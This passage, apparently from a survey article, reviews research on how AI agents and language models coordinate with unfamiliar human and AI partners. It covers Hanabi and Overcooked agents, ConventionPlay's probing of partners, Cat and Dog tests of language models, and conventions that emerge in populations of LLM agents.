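(Agents listed with 1,000 games used that many for each number of players, and the remaining open games to check their progress.)

With two players, OBL beat every agent trained on 1,000 human games, although it was trained on none. A clone trained on so few games is a poor model of people and a poor starting point for self-play. The full collection raised the score of its training partner by about 3 points with two players and 7 with three. Human data can therefore help a lot, but existing methods need large amounts of it.

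The population method did much worse than the clone's partner in two-player Hanabi, although Strouse and colleagues had found the reverse in Overcooked. Training with varied partners may be enough when the main problem is sharing a kitchen, but it is less likely to be enough when a partner's hints follow one of many possible codes and no training partner uses that code. This comparison is tentative because the organisers trained only one population-trained agent for each number of players.

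### What the recordings leave out

A large collection of games can still cover a narrow range of play. In the full collection behind the Challenge, the lowest two-player score is 1 and the average is 23.09. Lost games score 0, so the collection seems to contain none. The Hanab Live games that Fukushima and colleagues studied, which included lost games, averaged 18.52. An agent trained on the Challenge's games learns from good players when things go reasonably well, but not from the misunderstandings that make a team lose.

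Hu and colleagues did not filter the Board Game Arena games, which averaged only 15.88 points, so a clone trained on them learns people's mistakes along with their conventions. Regularised search removes some of the mistakes, but it cannot always distinguish them from conventions. For example, a search that does not account for the finesse rates playing a card that no hint has touched as too risky, and may stop the agent from doing it.

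The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* tested in several ways whether its proxies play like people. The two-player proxies predicted about 63 per cent of moves in unseen human games, slightly fewer than the clones. They gave hints about as often as people and had about as much information about the cards they played. In one game examined move by move, a proxy followed H-Group conventions 88 per cent of the time, mostly by giving or answering simple hints to play a card. These checks might not reveal the loss of a rare convention such as the finesse, which Fukushima and Puphal's smaller clones did lose.

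The choice of proxy also affects how good an agent looks. Level 4 OBL agents averaged 16.76 points with the proxy in the original OBL experiments and 21.04 with the Challenge's proxies. Hu and colleagues' baseline, an agent trained with a clone, averaged 23.19 with that clone but only 16.73 with people in their first test. Having practised with the clone raised the agent's score with it, but the difference is large enough to make any score with a proxy provisional. The Challenge's organisers say that people still need to play with their proxies directly.

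Each of these agents also treats human play as a single starting point, although a beginner and an H-Group expert may mean different things by the same hint. Hu and colleagues suggest adjusting the regularisation to each person over repeated games.

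## Can an agent work out its partner's convention, or change it, during play?

An agent may be able to learn its partner's convention from the partner's first few moves. Suppose Alice and Bob play several rounds of Cat and Dog, and Bob always uses the same one of the two codes. In a single round with a stranger, Alice should remove the wall, which earns 5. If she uses the light instead, she averages 0 in the first round, but she then knows Bob's code and can earn 10 in every later round. Over two rounds, both approaches average 10. Over three, using the light averages 20, while removing the wall earns 15.

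This works only because Bob doesn't change. If he also switched codes after a failure, he and Alice would still be using different codes in the second round. So an agent has to judge how willing its partner is to change, as well as which convention the partner is following.

### Learning to recognise a partner

Developers usually teach an agent to adapt by training it with many partners. They first train a population of agents by self-play, each from a different random start, so that the agents settle on different conventions. They then stop training these agents and train a new one to be the best partner for the population as a whole. If the population P contains m agents, the new agent's policy π should maximise

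(1/m) × Σ J(π, π′)

where the sum runs over the policies π′ in P. The new agent does not know which partner it has, but its network remembers earlier moves. To score well with everyone, it has to learn which early moves distinguish one partner from another.

Strouse and colleagues used a version of this method, called Fictitious Co-Play, to train their Overcooked agent. In one of their kitchens, the cooks can both circulate clockwise or both circulate anticlockwise, but they block each other if they go in different directions. A good partner would notice which way a person was going and go the same way.

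The researchers trained 32 self-play agents and kept three versions of each: one from before training, one from when it reached half its final reward, and one from the end of training.

Training with the early versions made a large difference. The Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game when partnered with a clone of human play, while an agent trained with only the 32 finished versions delivered 4.7. An agent trained with only four agents and their early versions still delivered 8.4. In these kitchens, learning to cope with unskilled partners seems to have mattered more than encountering many conventions.

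Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, who each played 20 one-minute games across five kitchens with agents from every training method. People delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with the clone-trained agent or with agents trained by self-play or in a group that learned together. They also preferred it to the others, although its lead over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047). The clone used to train that agent had learned from half the data in 25 recorded games, so a better clone might have produced a stronger competitor.

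The agents' behaviour may explain why people liked this partner. It spent more of each game moving than the other agents did, which probably means it got stuck less often. It also used the two cooking pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

### Separating the task from the partner

A single network trained in this way does not separate what the task requires from what one partner happens to do. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, divided the network into a task module g, which the agent uses with everyone, and a partner module hᵢ for each partner i. In situation s, the agent chooses action a with probability proportional to

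g(a | s) × hᵢ(a | z)

where z is the task module's summary of the situation. During training, a penalty keeps g close to the average of the agent's policies with all n partners:

D(s) = Σₐ | g(a | s) − (1/n) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s) |

Here πᵢ is the agent's policy with partner i. Suppose the agent plays Bob in Cat and Dog and trains with equal numbers of Alices using each code. When the wall is down, the best answer is the same with every Alice, so g puts nearly all its probability on naming the animal. When the light is on, half the Alices mean "cat" and half mean "dog", so g splits its probability between those two answers and gives almost none to bailing out.

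When a new Alice arrives, the agent keeps g and starts a new partner module. Since g already encodes that the agent should guess, the agent only has to learn what her signals mean. If the partners stay the same and the task changes, the agent can keep the partner modules and retrain g.

Shih and colleagues tested this design in a matching game, a block-placing game and a small version of Hanabi with one colour. Their agents generally adapted to new partners better than the comparison agents did. But the agent has to know which partner it is playing with and needs further training with each new one. The underlying model also assumes that a partner's choice in one situation doesn't help predict their choices in others. In Hanabi, a person who uses "red" to mean "play this" will probably use "blue" in the same way, so an agent that could make this inference would have less to learn.

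The researchers also tested whether people carry conventions from one task to another. They put the members of 23 pairs in separate rooms. Each person chose one of four options, and both earned a point if they chose the same good one. Some situations had two equally good options, so the pair needed a convention. After five tries at each of three situations, the pairs moved on to three new ones. They did much better on their first try when the two good options were the same as before than when they were different. People kept the convention they had formed with their partner and used it where it still applied.

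No one in this study played with an agent, but the researchers used the recorded choices to build some of the agents' partners. The agents' results with these partners were similar.

### When is it worth trying to lead?

An agent trained only with partners that never change has no reason to lead, because leading never worked in training. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) compares an agent with a new partner to a new chef in a professional kitchen, who can fit in with how the cooks already divide the work or suggest a better way. Suggesting a better way helps only if the cooks have the skills for it.

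Here is a small example. Two players earn 10 points per round if both follow convention A, 6 if both follow convention B, and nothing if they follow different ones. The agent's partner is using B. The partner may know only B, or may also know A, in which case it will switch permanently after seeing the agent try A once. With 20 rounds left, the possible totals are:

| | Partner knows only B | Partner knows both |
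|---|---|---|
| Agent follows B throughout | 120 | 120 |
| Agent tries A once, then uses the best convention the partner knows | 114 | 190 |

The price of a failed probe is 6 points, which the pair would have earned by using B in that round. A successful probe also sacrifices 6 points, but it gains 4 in each of the remaining 19 rounds. If n rounds remain and q is the probability that the partner knows both conventions, probing is better on average when

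4q(n − 1) > 6

With 20 rounds left, the agent should probe if the chance that its partner knows A is more than about 8 per cent. With five rounds left, that chance must be more than 37.5 per cent, and with two left, the agent should never probe.

Probing is less attractive when the partner has more inertia. The partner might need several failures before changing, as some of Cochran and Barrett's subjects did. If the agent has to try A three times, it gives up three rounds to find out whether the partner can switch. With 20 rounds left, probing is then worthwhile only if the chance that the partner knows A is more than about 26 per cent.

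### How ConventionPlay works

Sriraman and colleagues train an agent to make this kind of decision without giving it the probabilities. Their method has three stages:

1. **Find the conventions.** They train 30 or 40 agents separately by self-play, depending on the game, and pair every agent with every other. The results form a cross-play matrix X, in which Xᵢⱼ = J(πᵢ, πⱼ). Agents with the same convention do well and badly with the same partners, so their rows in the matrix are similar. A clustering algorithm groups agents with similar rows, and each group counts as one convention.
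2. **Train limited followers.** For each follower, the program selects at least two of the conventions, but never all of them. The follower trains only with agents that use those conventions, so it learns to adapt within that range.
3. **Train the final agent.** This agent learns to be the best partner for a population containing both the original agents, which never change convention, and the limited followers.

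The final agent receives no extra reward for influencing its partner. It learns to probe because probing raises its average score with this population. Only some partners will follow it to a better convention, and it can't tell which kind it has without trying.

Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in three two-player games:

- In a matching game, both players choose one of eight actions in each of 20 rounds. Each sees the partner's last three actions.
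- In a rendezvous game, the players move around a plane and have to meet at one of six landmarks. They have to commit to a landmark before they receive any reward for it.
- In a manufacturing game called Task-Relay, they build an object by one of five routes. Only the player holding the object can work on it, and changing tools takes time, so the other player should be preparing the next tool.

The ConventionPlay paper compares its method with Fictitious Co-Play, three methods that try to make the starting population more varied, and SyKLRBR. SyKLRBR trains agents in levels, and each level learns to partner with all the levels below it. Some of the training partners can therefore adapt, but those partners have trained with every convention, so the next level does not learn to discover a partner's limits.

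The test partners were all programs. They included agents with a fixed convention and limited followers, some trained by reinforcement learning and others programmed by hand. The table shows efficiency, which is the score as a percentage of the best possible with each partner, when every convention had a different value. Each row compares ConventionPlay with whichever earlier method did best.

| Game | Test partners | Best earlier method | ConventionPlay |
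|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Fixed convention | 95.3% | 86.0% |
| Matching | Trained followers | 64.2% | 81.1% |
| Matching | Hand-written followers | 49.1% | 51.0% |
| Rendezvous | Fixed convention | 88.4% | 96.7% |
| Rendezvous | Trained followers | 74.8% | 91.3% |
| Rendezvous | Hand-written followers | 62.9% | 77.7% |
| Manufacturing | Fixed convention | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| Manufacturing | Trained followers | 18.2% | 67.4% |
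| Manufacturing | Hand-written followers | 28.5% | 68.1% |

(Averages over five training runs, using the clustering algorithm described above.)

ConventionPlay did best with every kind of follower, though its two-point lead with hand-written followers in the matching game is smaller than the variation between its training runs. The largest gains came in the manufacturing game, where earlier agents often failed because each player kept waiting for the other to commit to a route. An agent that has learned to lead can choose the route itself.

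Probing clearly hurt ConventionPlay's performance in the matching game. When the partner always used the least valuable convention, most other agents matched it within one to three rounds, while ConventionPlay took three to six. Sriraman and colleagues put the overall loss with fixed partners at 0 to 5 per cent of reward, but the table shows a nine-point loss of efficiency in this game. The two measures probably differ because the agent has most reason to probe when its partner uses a low-value convention, and such partners contribute little to average reward but count fully towards average efficiency.

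If all the conventions have the same value, leading a partner from one to another gains nothing. In seven of the nine tests with equal values, ConventionPlay's efficiency was one to seven points lower than the best earlier method's.

Two agents that both try to lead can also coordinate poorly. In an earlier workshop version, Sriraman and colleagues paired each agent with a copy of itself. In a matching game with unequal payoffs, ConventionPlay reached 60 per cent efficiency, the lowest of four methods, while SyKLRBR reached 92 per cent. ConventionPlay had trained with partners that kept to their convention and partners that followed, but never with another agent that was probing it. In the rendezvous game, however, ConventionPlay scored the highest of the four.

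### Conventions that the population lacks

With a human partner, an agent may face a convention that none of its training partners used. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked in which players can cook onion or tomato soup. Tomato soup takes many extra moves, so self-play produces a population that cooks only onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still collect only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent, which had never trained with such a partner, disrupted the person's plan.

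More training runs would not solve this, because each would optimise for the same reward. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce poor partners if the reward does not reflect how people approach the task. They also warn that complex games might need an unrealistically large population. Hanabi is probably one of these games. In the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, the population-trained agent did worse than several other agents when paired with human proxies in two-player games.

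One response is to search for conventions that are incompatible with each other but work well in self-play. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes such a method, CoMeDi, and a test of it with people in Overcooked. Ordinary self-play found a convention that worked well in only half of the situations specific to one convention or another, so an agent that knew only this convention would often have been wrong. CoMeDi was the only agent whose average score with people was higher than that of an expert human partner (p = 0.045). However, it did worse than ConventionPlay with limited followers, which suggests that success with people and with programmed partners can require different things.

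ConventionPlay can use a population from any source, but it cannot add conventions that the population lacks. Its grouping also depends entirely on scores, and the researchers had to specify the number of groups, which they knew because they had designed the games.

Developers could instead look for groups in recordings of people. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a finishing task that a person and a robot could complete in a very large number of ways, though people used only a few main strategies. The researchers grouped the recordings by strategy, and their robot then worked out a new person's type during the task. Grouping recordings makes the population more likely to include the strategies people use, but it requires data from people, as training agents on human data does.

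### How common is each convention?

Sriraman and colleagues also assume that a partner is equally likely to follow any of the conventions. Self-play finds some conventions much more often than others, but Sriraman and colleagues argue that these frequencies are a poor guide to how common each convention will be among people. They tested the assumption separately in a matching game with four equally valuable conventions, some hard for self-play to find. Giving each convention equal weight in training raised the score by up to 40 per cent. But the test partners were also spread evenly over the four conventions, so the assumption was true by design.

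People's conventions are rarely spread so evenly. In most countries, nearly everyone drives on the same side of the road. In the example with conventions A and B, suppose equal weighting leads an agent to believe there is a 50 per cent chance its partner knows A, when the real figure is 5 per cent. With 20 rounds left, probing lowers the agent's average score only from 120 points to 117.8. With five rounds left, probing lowers it from 30 to 24.8, a loss of about a sixth. Equal weights may be a sensible starting point when developers know nothing about the partners, but even a few observations of a community could improve on them.

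### What a probe costs a person

An agent's failed probe loses only a few points when its partner is a program, but a human partner may think the agent is careless or isn't listening. Siu and colleagues found that people can strongly dislike a partner that ignores their hints, even when the team scores well.

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues studied this problem in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017). In their experiment, 51 people used a joystick to direct a robot arm in a table-clearing task. A person might steer towards the left bottle when the robot had information that the right one was a better choice.

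The robot's model of the person has a parameter α, called adaptability, which is the probability that a person who sees the robot following a different plan will switch to it rather than keep their own. α is unknown at the start, so the robot can begin by moving straight ahead, which is consistent with going to either bottle, and see how the person responds. If the person starts steering to the right, the robot continues to the better bottle. If the person insists on the left one, the robot gives way.

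Only the robot can move the arm, so a robot rewarded for the task alone would always ignore the person. The researchers therefore penalized the robot for each step on which it appeared to be following a different plan from the person's. If the person is stubborn, the expected penalties outweigh the benefit of the better bottle, so the robot follows the person's plan.

The adaptive robot performed better than one that always followed the person's preference, and people trusted the two about equally. Nikolaidis and colleagues note that a robot that always went to the better bottle performed the task as well as possible by definition, but people trusted it less.

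ConventionPlay has no such penalty for disagreement, so an agent trained this way is likely to probe people too often. In the example with A and B, suppose each probe reduces trust by an amount worth 10 points. With 20 rounds left, the agent should then probe only if there is more than a 21 per cent chance that the partner knows A, compared with 8 per cent when the loss of trust is ignored. Developers would have to measure this loss with people, and it may well differ between a game and a job.

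Adaptation can also increase trust. In a study of 119 people, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) found that teams scored higher with an agent that adapted to its partner's strategy than with either of two other agents. People also trusted the adaptive agent more than one trained simply as the best response to its training partners, and found working with it more fluent.

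### How people do it

People who meet a new partner also combine following with leading. In the workshop version of their research, Sriraman and colleagues give the example of two strangers who each speak several languages, some of which they share. One tries a language, notices how well the other copes, and perhaps tries another before they settle on one. ConventionPlay's probing is similar, but people usually have a better idea of what to try first because they have learned from earlier partners which conventions are common. The new partner's accent or the meeting place may narrow the choice further.

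People can also find out what a partner knows without risking a failed move. A Hanabi player can ask before the game whether the others use the finesse, and teach it to anyone who doesn't. The agents in these experiments could find out what a partner knew only by making moves in the game, some of which were bound to fail.

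## Do language models start from conventions as people do?

Language models differ from both people and reinforcement learning agents. They learn to predict text from a very large collection of human writing, and most are then trained further to follow instructions. Their training text therefore includes examples of alphabetical order, warning lights and ordinary conversation, and probably some advice on Hanabi. They can also play a new game from a written description, without practising it. If a shared background is enough for strangers to coordinate, two language models should be able to coordinate even when different companies trained them.

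Hayler and colleagues tested this in nine small games, including Cat and Dog, with two kinds of agent. A text agent reads the rules, its role and what it has seen so far, then chooses one action. A code agent reads only the rules and writes a program that plays both roles. In the prompts, the researchers said that the partner would come from an independent developer and asked for play that would work with such a partner.

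### Two natural codes

The table shows how the code agents' programs scored in Cat and Dog.

| Model that wrote the program | With itself | With another program by the same model | With programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |

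This looks much like the result for agents trained by self-play, which score 10 with their own copies and average about 0 with each other. Removing the wall would have earned 5 with any sensible partner. The middle column is based on only three pairs of programs per model, so it is a rough guide, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 seem to have consistently favored one code, while Claude Opus 4.5 did not.

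The models' written reasoning shows where the codes came from. In one game between text agents, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that neither code was inherently better but argued that an action such as turning on a light usually goes with the first option, which was the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "light on = dog" the natural convention because a light is an active warning. The pair lost 10 points. Both arguments are reasonable, and a person could have made either. But Alice needs to be more than 75 per cent confident that Bob shares her code, and an argument for one code is not evidence that three quarters of partners will accept it.

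Code agents often relied on alphabetical order as a focal point, but it did not lead them all to the same pairing. Cat comes before dog, so many programs paired "cat" with "on", which they treated as the first signal. Others treated the light as a binary digit, with off as 0 and on as 1, and so paired "cat" with "off". Strict alphabetical order would also put "off" before "on". The order of the animals depends on the language too, since the German *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

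Text agents have a further problem: they never write down a whole code, so nothing forces them to use the same one for both animals. Hayler and colleagues gave each model the same position 100 times to estimate its policy. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned the light on, whichever animal they saw. Perhaps "on" seems a natural sign for whichever animal is there, but if the light is always on, Bob can't use it to tell which animal Alice saw. Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 53 per cent of games with a copy of itself, about as often as if Bob had guessed by tossing a coin.

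Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played as a cautious stranger should. They nearly always removed the wall as Alice and bailed out as Bob when they saw only a light.

### Playing with an identical copy

A model with a stable idea of which code is natural could safely use that code with a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues therefore told the model in the prompt that its partner was an identical instance of the same model. The best response would be to pick the natural code and score 10.

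Instead, GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent, and the rest of the time it turned the light on for both animals. An Alice that plays this way averages only about 0.25 points if Bob guesses from the light. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall more than 95 per cent of the time without the note, but with it they did so only about half the time when the animal was a dog.

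In Mehta, Starmer and Sugden's experiment, people paid to match a partner changed many of their answers and matched more often. The language models also changed their behaviour when the prompt gave them a reason to expect agreement, but they did not settle on the same answer. They had the kinds of association that people use to make focal points, but did not reliably predict which one a partner would use, even when the partner was the same model.

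The comparison with people is incomplete because Hayler and colleagues did not test people on Cat and Dog. Some people would surely persuade themselves to use a code too. The payoffs make the wall the right choice for strangers, but they do not show how many strangers would choose it.

### Wording and effort

Changing a game's wording doesn't change its payoffs, so it should matter only if it makes one code more obvious. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also bailed out more often as Alice, and even more often when the researchers translated the game into German. People respond to labels too, as Schelling's respondents did with heads and tails, but these models moved between safe play and signalling with no sign that the new labels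 made agreement more or less likely.

Many models can reason at greater or lesser length before they answer, but more reasoning did not reliably help. Paired with a copy of itself, GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points at low reasoning effort and 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues report the same tendency for Grok 4.1 Fast, though its differences could be due to chance. In the transcripts, more effort made these models more likely to invent a shared convention and assume that their partner followed it.

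Newer and larger models went the other way. The table shows how often each one removed the wall as Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is a later and generally more capable model than GPT-5.2, yet it removed the wall far less often. Some reasoning seems necessary, because the two small models that played safely did much worse when the researchers turned their reasoning off. But a model that reasons for longer can conclude either that a code is arbitrary, and so should be avoided, or that it is natural, and so its partner will use it. Neither reasoning effort nor general ability determines which conclusion it reaches.

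### Where shared meanings help

The models did far better when the signals had some connection to what they stood for. In Hint-Guess, a hinter and a guesser each hold cards with two features, such as a letter and a number. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows a card from their own hand. Suppose the guesser holds A1 and B2, the target is B2, and the hinter holds A1 and C3. Showing C3 works, although it shares nothing with B2, because a hinter who meant A1 would have shown A1.

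The text agents that Hayler and colleagues tested matched people's average score of 0.75 out of 1 in this game. In test positions like the one above, all four models always gave the hint a person would give. In harder positions, which also required judging partial similarity, they did so 94 per cent of the time. The models were reasoning about intent, as beginners at Hanabi do to understand a first hint. This reasoning worked between models from different companies, without any training on the game.

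Code agents did poorly at Hint-Guess because their programs sorted the cards or matched them by position instead of by features. Writing a program in advance may encourage a fixed rule, whereas a text agent would look at the actual cards.

An arbitrary order can also be a good focal point if there is only one obvious way to apply it. In Tiny Hanabi, a very small game from Foerster and colleagues' research on action decoding, each player gets a card numbered 1 or 2, and the first player can use their move to signal which card they hold. Hayler and colleagues named the two signalling moves A and C and changed the payoffs so that two opposite codes both earned 10 and a safe move earned 8. Nearly every program paired A with 1 and C with 2, and pairs of programs written by different models averaged 9.53. A method like Other-Play, which ignores labels, would have chosen the safe move and earned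 8.

With the original payoffs, only the reverse pairing, A with 2 and C with 1, earns the full 10. Some programs followed the payoffs and others alphabetical order, so the average score between models fell to 6.48. In another game, one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest, 1.01, while a big red arrow pointed to a different lever. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six of its programs, and Gemini 3 Pro chose the one with the higher payoff. Either choice would have worked if both models had made it. An arrow cannot distract a reinforcement learning agent that is given only the payoffs. Richer background knowledge can therefore help strangers coordinate, but it can also lead them to different choices.

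Language models have one clear advantage over learning by trial and error. In a game with a hidden tiger or trampoline, Alice can see which one Bob's lever will release, and the team gains only if she jumps and he releases the trampoline. Never jumping and never pulling is an equilibrium, and two widely used reinforcement learning methods usually settle on it. Code agents from several companies found the better policy by reasoning about both players' moves at once, so they did not need two experiments to coincide by luck, as the Cat and Dog learners did.

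### Writing the principle down

Zero-shot coordination allows developers to share a general rule, and for a language model the rule can be a paragraph in the prompt. Hayler and colleagues call this a coordination-friendly definition. Their hand-written version instructs the model to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The model is to check whether a different, equivalent signal would have worked as well, and whether two symmetrical players could have swapped roles. Other-Play enforces the same rule by relabelling.

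In Cat and Dog, the paragraph worked almost perfectly. Four text agents, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored exactly 5 in all sixteen pairings, though each pairing played only five games. Showing the models examples of good coordination from three other games worked much less well, and some pairings still averaged below zero. The models evidently followed a stated principle more reliably than they inferred one from examples.

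Results from other games are more mixed. The table shows how text agents did when playing with copies of themselves, without and with the paragraph. A game counts as a failure if its score falls to a threshold the researchers set for that game.

| Game | Model | Average score | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.75 → 5.00 | 53% → 0% |
| Cat and Dog | GPT-5.2 | 4.50 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% |
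| Ten-round signalling | Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.80 → 50.00 | 4% → 0% |
| Ten-round signalling | GPT-5.2 | 82.71 → 50.00 | 16% → 0% |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equal codes | Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.80 → 7.78 | 21% → 3% |
| Tiny Hanabi, two equal codes | GPT-5.2 | 7.88 → 7.20 | 20% → 13% |

The ten-round game is Cat and Dog with different labels, played repeatedly with the same partner. Without the paragraph, the models usually found a code in the first rounds and then used it, as people do. When the paragraph was included, they gave up points to reveal the answer in every round and scored exactly 50 out of a possible 100. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and point out that off-belief learning would behave similarly, because it ignores conventions formed during play.

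The paragraph lowered the failure rate in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But the average score rose in only five of those eleven cases. Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a failure is. Hayler and colleagues prefer too much caution to confident misunderstanding, which makes sense for vehicles but less so for a card game.

Caution can also cause failures. In another game, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. With the paragraph, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents had far fewer very bad outcomes, but their overall failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent because each kept waiting for the other to go first. Crossing requires one player to take an arbitrary role, which the paragraph discourages.

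For code agents, the paragraph raised the average between different models in Cat and Dog from −0.51 to 4.46. It also led them to consistently choose the lever with the higher reward over the one with the red arrow, although it gives no advice on that choice. Gains in the other games were modest at best. In Tiny Hanabi with two equal codes, the paragraph lowered the average from 9.53 to 7.10, because the models gave up an alphabetical code that nearly all of them had shared. The models using the paragraph's test check whether an equivalent code exists, but Alice needs to know how many partners would choose the same one.

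Hayler and colleagues also used a program to search for a better definition. One model proposed changes, and the program kept versions whose resulting policies scored well in cross-play in Cat and Dog and the bridge game. The winning definition is about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written one. It recommends actions that make sense under several readings a partner might have, and warns against those that depend on the partner guessing one unstated reason. Grok 4.1 Fast scored higher as a text agent with this definition than with the hand-written one. Gains for other models were modest and did not appear in every test.

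### Language models at Hanabi

People have written a lot about Hanabi, and the models can draw on that writing, so the game can test whether they start from a taught system. In a small version with three colours and three ranks, Hayler and colleagues found that most failures happened because one player assumed a convention that the other did not follow. The player receiving a hint often relied on the "Good Touch Principle", by which players hint only at cards that the team will eventually play, but the player giving the hint had ignored it. The models had evidently learned part of the human system but did not apply it consistently in both roles. Neither coordination-friendly definition improved their scores in this game.

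The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* tested the effect of describing a system of conventions in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025 that reasons before answering, played with the Challenge's human proxies. One prompt described only the current position, and the other also described the H-Group conventions.

| Players | Position only | With the H-Group conventions | Best agent without a language model |
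|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.43 | 9.91 | 21.04 |
| 3 | 14.38 | 14.62 | 14.03 |

The description nearly doubled the two-player average, to 9.91. But the median two-player score was 0 with either prompt, so the team lost all three lives in at least half its games. With the description, the remaining games must have averaged about 20 or more. The model could apparently play well with H-Group partners when it had the conventions in its prompt and the team didn't lose all its lives.

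With three players, the description made almost no difference, and the paper does not explain why. The model led narrowly, but its lead is uncertain because it played only 100 games, while every other agent played 1,000. The off-belief learning agent that won with two players also did not take part.

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models at Hanabi in teams of two to five, mostly with copies of themselves. They varied how much help the prompt gave. The simplest version described the position and what each player had learned directly from hints. A second version also listed what each hidden card could still be, gave general strategy advice, and asked the model to calculate probabilities. A third removed the list and had the model keep its own notes from turn to turn.

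Models trained to reason at length generally averaged more than 13 points, and the others less than 10. The strongest reached about 15 to 18 under partial scoring. The four best models scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower when they kept their own notes, because they lost track of who knew what. Off-belief learning agents scored almost 21 points under strict scoring with grounded play alone. The language models therefore lost many of their points by failing to track what each player knew, a task that doesn't depend on conventions. The four best models predate most of those in the Cat and Dog experiments, and newer ones may keep better notes.

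Different models given the same prompt could still play in different styles. With the barest prompt, o4-mini discarded only when the team had run out of hint tokens, and it discarded more often when the prompt gave more help. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until the team had lost two lives and then became careful. Yet when Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok 3 Mini agent into teams of the weaker o4-mini, the average score rose by about 1.7 points, to a level between what each model scored with its own copies. Reinforcement learning agents with clashing conventions usually score far lower together than either does with its own copies.

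This result comes from only one pair of models, and partial scoring hides some of the damage from misread hints. It could mean that the models learned compatible conventions from human writing, or that they used so few conventions that little could clash, as in grounded play. Measuring their convention gap would help decide between these explanations, since the gap should be well above zero in the first case and near zero in the second.

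A small model can learn another model's habits by imitation. Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Hanabi games played by o3 and Grok 3 Mini. Before training, it rarely pointed out 1s early and played them; afterward, it did so reliably. Exposure to human text had not been enough to teach this small model one of the simplest habits in the game.

### Conventions that grow in a population

Most of these tests give the models one chance or one game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) let groups of agents build a convention over many meetings, much as Cochran and Barrett did with people. A population usually had 24 agents, all running the same language model. On each step, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters. Each agent gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

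Each agent saw both players' choices and the results from its own last five meetings. The prompt did not mention a population, and no agent could see meetings between others. Populations of each of the four models tested still settled on a single shared letter. Three of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so within about 15 rounds of play by the whole population. Populations of 200 agents converged at a similar speed.

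The researchers could follow the process closely in Llama 3.1 70B because the agents chose between only two letters, Q and M. An agent that succeeded in its first meeting kept its letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and one that failed switched 97.3 per cent of the time. This is almost exactly ordinary win-stay/lose-shift, without the inertia that Cochran and Barrett found in people.

The agents' responses to a second failure helped to break the symmetry. They had no significant preference between the letters on the first choice, but one appeared by the third:

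- An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next in 84.8 per cent of cases.
- An agent with the mirror-image history, Q and then M, chose Q next in only 45.1 per cent.

A rule that treated the letters alike would have given the same figure for both. Overall, 56.3 per cent of third choices were M. Later partners more often encountered M and succeeded with it, so they kept it, and the small preference grew into a consensus. Ashery and colleagues conclude that testing one agent at a time can miss a bias that appears only in a group.

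Agents' individual preferences can also affect which convention forms. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, they overwhelmingly started with A, and the population always settled on it. People trying to pick the same number similarly chose 1. The models behaved as if they had a focal point when there was an obvious first option, and otherwise found a convention through feedback.

A settled convention could be fragile. Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, and measured what share of the population it took to convert everyone else. The share ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and which letter was in use. They cite experiments in which about 25 per cent was enough to change a convention among people. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter even without any such agents. The agents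 remembered at most five meetings, which probably made change easier because they soon forgot how long the old convention had worked.

Every population contained copies of only one model, so its members could all share a lean towards M. The experiment did not test whether a mixed population, with some models leaning towards M and others towards Q, would converge as easily.

### Following a visible majority

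In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each agent starts with one of two arbitrary opinions. On each step, one agent sees a list of everyone else's current opinions and chooses its own again. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached complete agreement in all 20 simulations, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

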